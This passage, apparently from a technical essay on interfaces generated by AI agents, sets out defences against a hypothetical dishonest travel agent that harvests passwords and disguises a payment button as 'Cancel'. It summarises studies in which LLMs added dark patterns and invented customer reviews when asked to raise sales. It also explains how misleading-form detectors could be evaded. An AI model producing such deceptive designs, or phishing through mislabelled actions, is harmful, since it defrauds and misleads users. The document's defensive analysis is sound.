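A2UI's disclaimer makes developers responsible for cleaning input, setting a content security policy, isolating embedded content and handling credentials securely. Most of these measures deal with hostile code or outside content, and the travel agent's form contains neither. The duty to handle credentials securely does apply to the form, but the disclaimer doesn't explain what it involves. A developer who had read only Wang and Tian's guide might not know about this duty.

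### Models that mislead without an attacker

An honest company can also end up with a misleading interface if it asks a model to raise sales. Researchers call an interface a *deceptive design* or *dark pattern* if it steers people against their own interests, for example with a false deadline or a membership that is hard to cancel.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to build web pages for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product page and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked twice for changes that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or attract more subscribers. The researchers kept only sessions with neutral requests, which stated a goal without saying how to reach it, such as by naming a button or colour.

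Fourteen of the 20 pages had no deceptive designs in their first version, but all 20 had at least one in their final version, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT added discounts, limited-time offers and customer reviews without warning participants that these might be deceptive. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications. Some of the designs are debatable, since a shop can honour a discount, but a review by a customer who doesn't exist is false.

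In a larger test, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Deception at Scale*) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 write HTML and CSS for 15 parts of a shopping site and explain their design choices. Reviewers with a background in interaction design examined all 1,080 components, and the researchers counted a deceptive design only if at least two reviewers agreed on it.

In the study, 55.8% of the components had at least one deceptive design. The rate ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini, but it varied more by type of component. All 72 banners for special offers had a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels. Some membership cancellation forms had a button to pause the membership but no way to cancel it.

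The instructions in the prompt also affected how often designs were deceptive. When the prompt didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of components had a deceptive design. Adding ordinary business goals, such as maximising revenue and order size, raised this to 68.3%. Adding rules about usability lowered it to 46.7%, but that difference is small enough to be chance. A host can't see the instructions a remote agent's operator gives its model, and an instruction to raise sales may be enough to make deceptive designs more common.

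These rates include mild cases. About a fifth of the deceptive designs used colour to try to influence people, for example with a red button meant to create urgency. Another tenth left out information, often a privacy policy, that a complete website might show elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would help, using six types of component and two models. The share of components with deceptive designs was 54.2% with no added instructions, 48.6% when the prompt told the model to avoid such designs, 45.8% when it included a definition of deception, and 38.9% when it listed human values such as privacy and informed consent. The differences were not statistically significant. The improvement from the list of values came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

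All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The pressure towards deceptive design could persist, because models learn from websites that use it and companies will keep asking for designs that increase sales.

#### What a catalog could prevent

Both studies tested models that wrote code, and a catalog would probably prevent some of the problems the studies found. If the host controls the styling, the agent can't choose a red button to create urgency. The host can also give every dialog a close button, which was missing from many of the sign-up forms Chen and colleagues examined.

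Other rules can go into the component schemas. ZenBusiness' *Velo and A2UI* describes a company's own agent interface, in which the components enforce layout and accessibility rules. A host could enforce simple honesty rules in the same way. For example, Chen and colleagues found product lists that showed high ratings without the number of voters, so a `Rating` component could require that number. The agent could still invent the number, or write "Loved by everyone" in a `Text` component.

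### Software that looks for misleading forms

Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, tested whether software could catch harmful interfaces before the host draws them. They generated 3,000 harmless interface descriptions for uses such as booking and online shopping, then altered harmless ones to make 1,000 malicious ones. The alterations included both of the travel agent's tricks, adding password and card fields to forms and putting a harmless label on a button that deleted an account. All 4,000 descriptions passed schema validation.

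The detectors used 18 numbers for each form, including the number of components, the depth of nesting, a count of words such as "password", and a mismatch score. The mismatch score was the number of buttons with a harmless label but a risky action, divided by the total number of components.

The best detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained on labelled examples of harmless and malicious forms. In a test on 800 other forms, it caught 148 of the 200 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the 600 harmless ones. An autoencoder, a neural network trained only on harmless forms, caught 147 but wrongly flagged 39. A new host with no record of past attacks could still train an autoencoder this way.

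Added password fields were fairly easy to catch because of their keywords. Swapped labels were the hardest to catch, since relabeling one button among 20 components barely changes the score for the whole form. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately, which should help.

The data were synthetic, and nobody tried to evade the detectors. The travel agent could avoid the keywords by asking for "the code you use to open your email". It could also defeat the mismatch score by giving its purchase event a harmless name. The score is more useful when an intruder alters a message from an honest agent, because that agent's server acts on the event's real name.

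False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where a quarter of the forms were malicious. If one form in 1,000 were malicious and the random forest performed as it did in the test, then for every 100,000 forms it would catch 74 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones. A host could use these warnings to decide which agents to investigate, but blocking every flagged form would mostly inconvenience honest companies.

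### Decisions the host can keep for itself

Uddin and Hajira tested how well detectors work, and Chen and colleagues tested how well prompts work. The reasons for the following measures come from how hosts and protocols work, not from trial results.

#### Naming the responsible agent

The host can name the company responsible for a form, in a part of the screen where the agent can't draw. "This form is from Example Travel" gives the user a reason to wonder why a travel company wants a work password. The name should come from the host's own records, because a dishonest agent can put any name on its card. Chromium's findings suggest that a familiar name and logo would work better than a border, but many people would miss either.

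#### Reserving login and payment

The host can also forbid agents from asking for passwords and card numbers, and provide its own windows for signing in and paying. The travel agent would request a payment, and the host would display the amount and the recipient. A user who pressed the false "Cancel" button would then at most open the host's payment window, where they could refuse. This doesn't help if the travel company already has the user's card number.

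The rule on passwords is harder to enforce, because a host that searches for forbidden words has the same difficulty as the detectors. But the rule does make password requests unusual, and some users will notice when one appears outside the usual window.

#### Confirming the actual action

A confirmation protects the user only if the host generates its text from the action it is about to carry out. If the agent has labelled a payment button "Cancel", the host should ask "Pay €412 to Example Travel?" instead of repeating the false label. The host must also show the whole action. CIRCL (2026), a security centre in Luxembourg, lists another OpenClaw flaw, in which the approval screen cut off the end of long commands. An attacker could start a command with something harmless and hide the hostile part at the end.

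The host can describe a payment or a function accurately because it carries them out itself. When a button sends an event to a remote agent, the host can describe only what the message contains. It could display "Send this fare number to Example Travel", but it can't guarantee that the company will cancel anything.

A host can't practically ask the user about every click, so it has to choose which actions need confirmation. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agents to assume that a tool supplied by a website changes something, unless its description or annotations clearly indicate that it doesn't. The website's owner writes those descriptions, so a host shouldn't rely on them when it doesn't know the owner and a mistake would be serious.

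A second model could help with this decision by comparing a button's label with its action. Google uses a separate model to check the actions of the agent in its Chrome browser, and isolates that model from untrusted content so that planted text can't influence it. A model that checks labels couldn't be isolated as fully, because it would have to read text that the agent wrote.

#### Giving each agent a smaller catalog

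A travel-booking agent needs dates, airports and passenger details, but not a general text field, so the host can offer it a catalog that includes a `PassengerDetails` component with labels written by the host. Few users would type a password into a field labeled "Surname", but the agent could still ask for one in an ordinary chat message, without a native form.

Buttons can have fixed meanings too:

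```json
"CancelButton": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "component": {"const": "CancelButton"}
  },
  "required": ["component"]
}
```

The agent can place this button but can't set its label or action. The host's code labels it "Cancel" and closes the form when the user clicks it. The host would also have to leave the general `Button` out of the catalog, or the agent could still use it. Every other action, such as searching for flights or reviewing a purchase, would then need its own button, so the host's developers would have more to build and the agent could do less.

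The host also has to enforce the smaller catalog. A dishonest agent can name a catalog that isn't on the list the renderer sent it, and if a single renderer holds every catalog, it might draw the text field anyway. In A2UI's software, developers specify the catalogs when they set up the message processor, so a host can give each agent its own processor with only the catalogs that agent may use.

Removing the text field is the strongest of these measures against the travel agent's form, because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. It also barely limits agents that only display charts or offer a few choices. The host can't do this for an agent that must collect long answers in the user's own words, so it has to rely more on naming the company and controlling payments.

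### The same travel agent with free code

If the travel company supplies an HTML page instead, the page can ask for the password and mislabel the purchase in the same way. It can also display a copy of the host's payment window. A sandboxed iframe doesn't prevent any of this or stop the page from sending what the user types to the company's server.

An agent that writes code can also pressure users in ways that A2UI's basic catalog doesn't support. In the study by Krauß and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT suggested a prompt that appears when the user moves the mouse to close the page.

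The host can still name the company, but only outside the frame. A page that looks different from the host may alert the user, unless the host has passed its colours and fonts to the page. NHIMG, a security publisher, warns that a trusted host window can make untrusted content seem approved, and recommends controlling a page's appearance separately from its access to tools.

Confirmations work equally well for code and specifications when the action goes through the host. In MCP Apps, the host receives the name and arguments of each tool call, so it can describe the call in its own window. But the host still depends on the company's server to do what the tool's name suggests.

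The host can't reliably forbid password fields inside the frame, because a script can add one later or draw something that only looks like a text field. The host also can't restrict the page to a smaller catalog of components. It can let the page call fewer tools, which limits what a misleading button can do through the host but not what information the page can request from the user.
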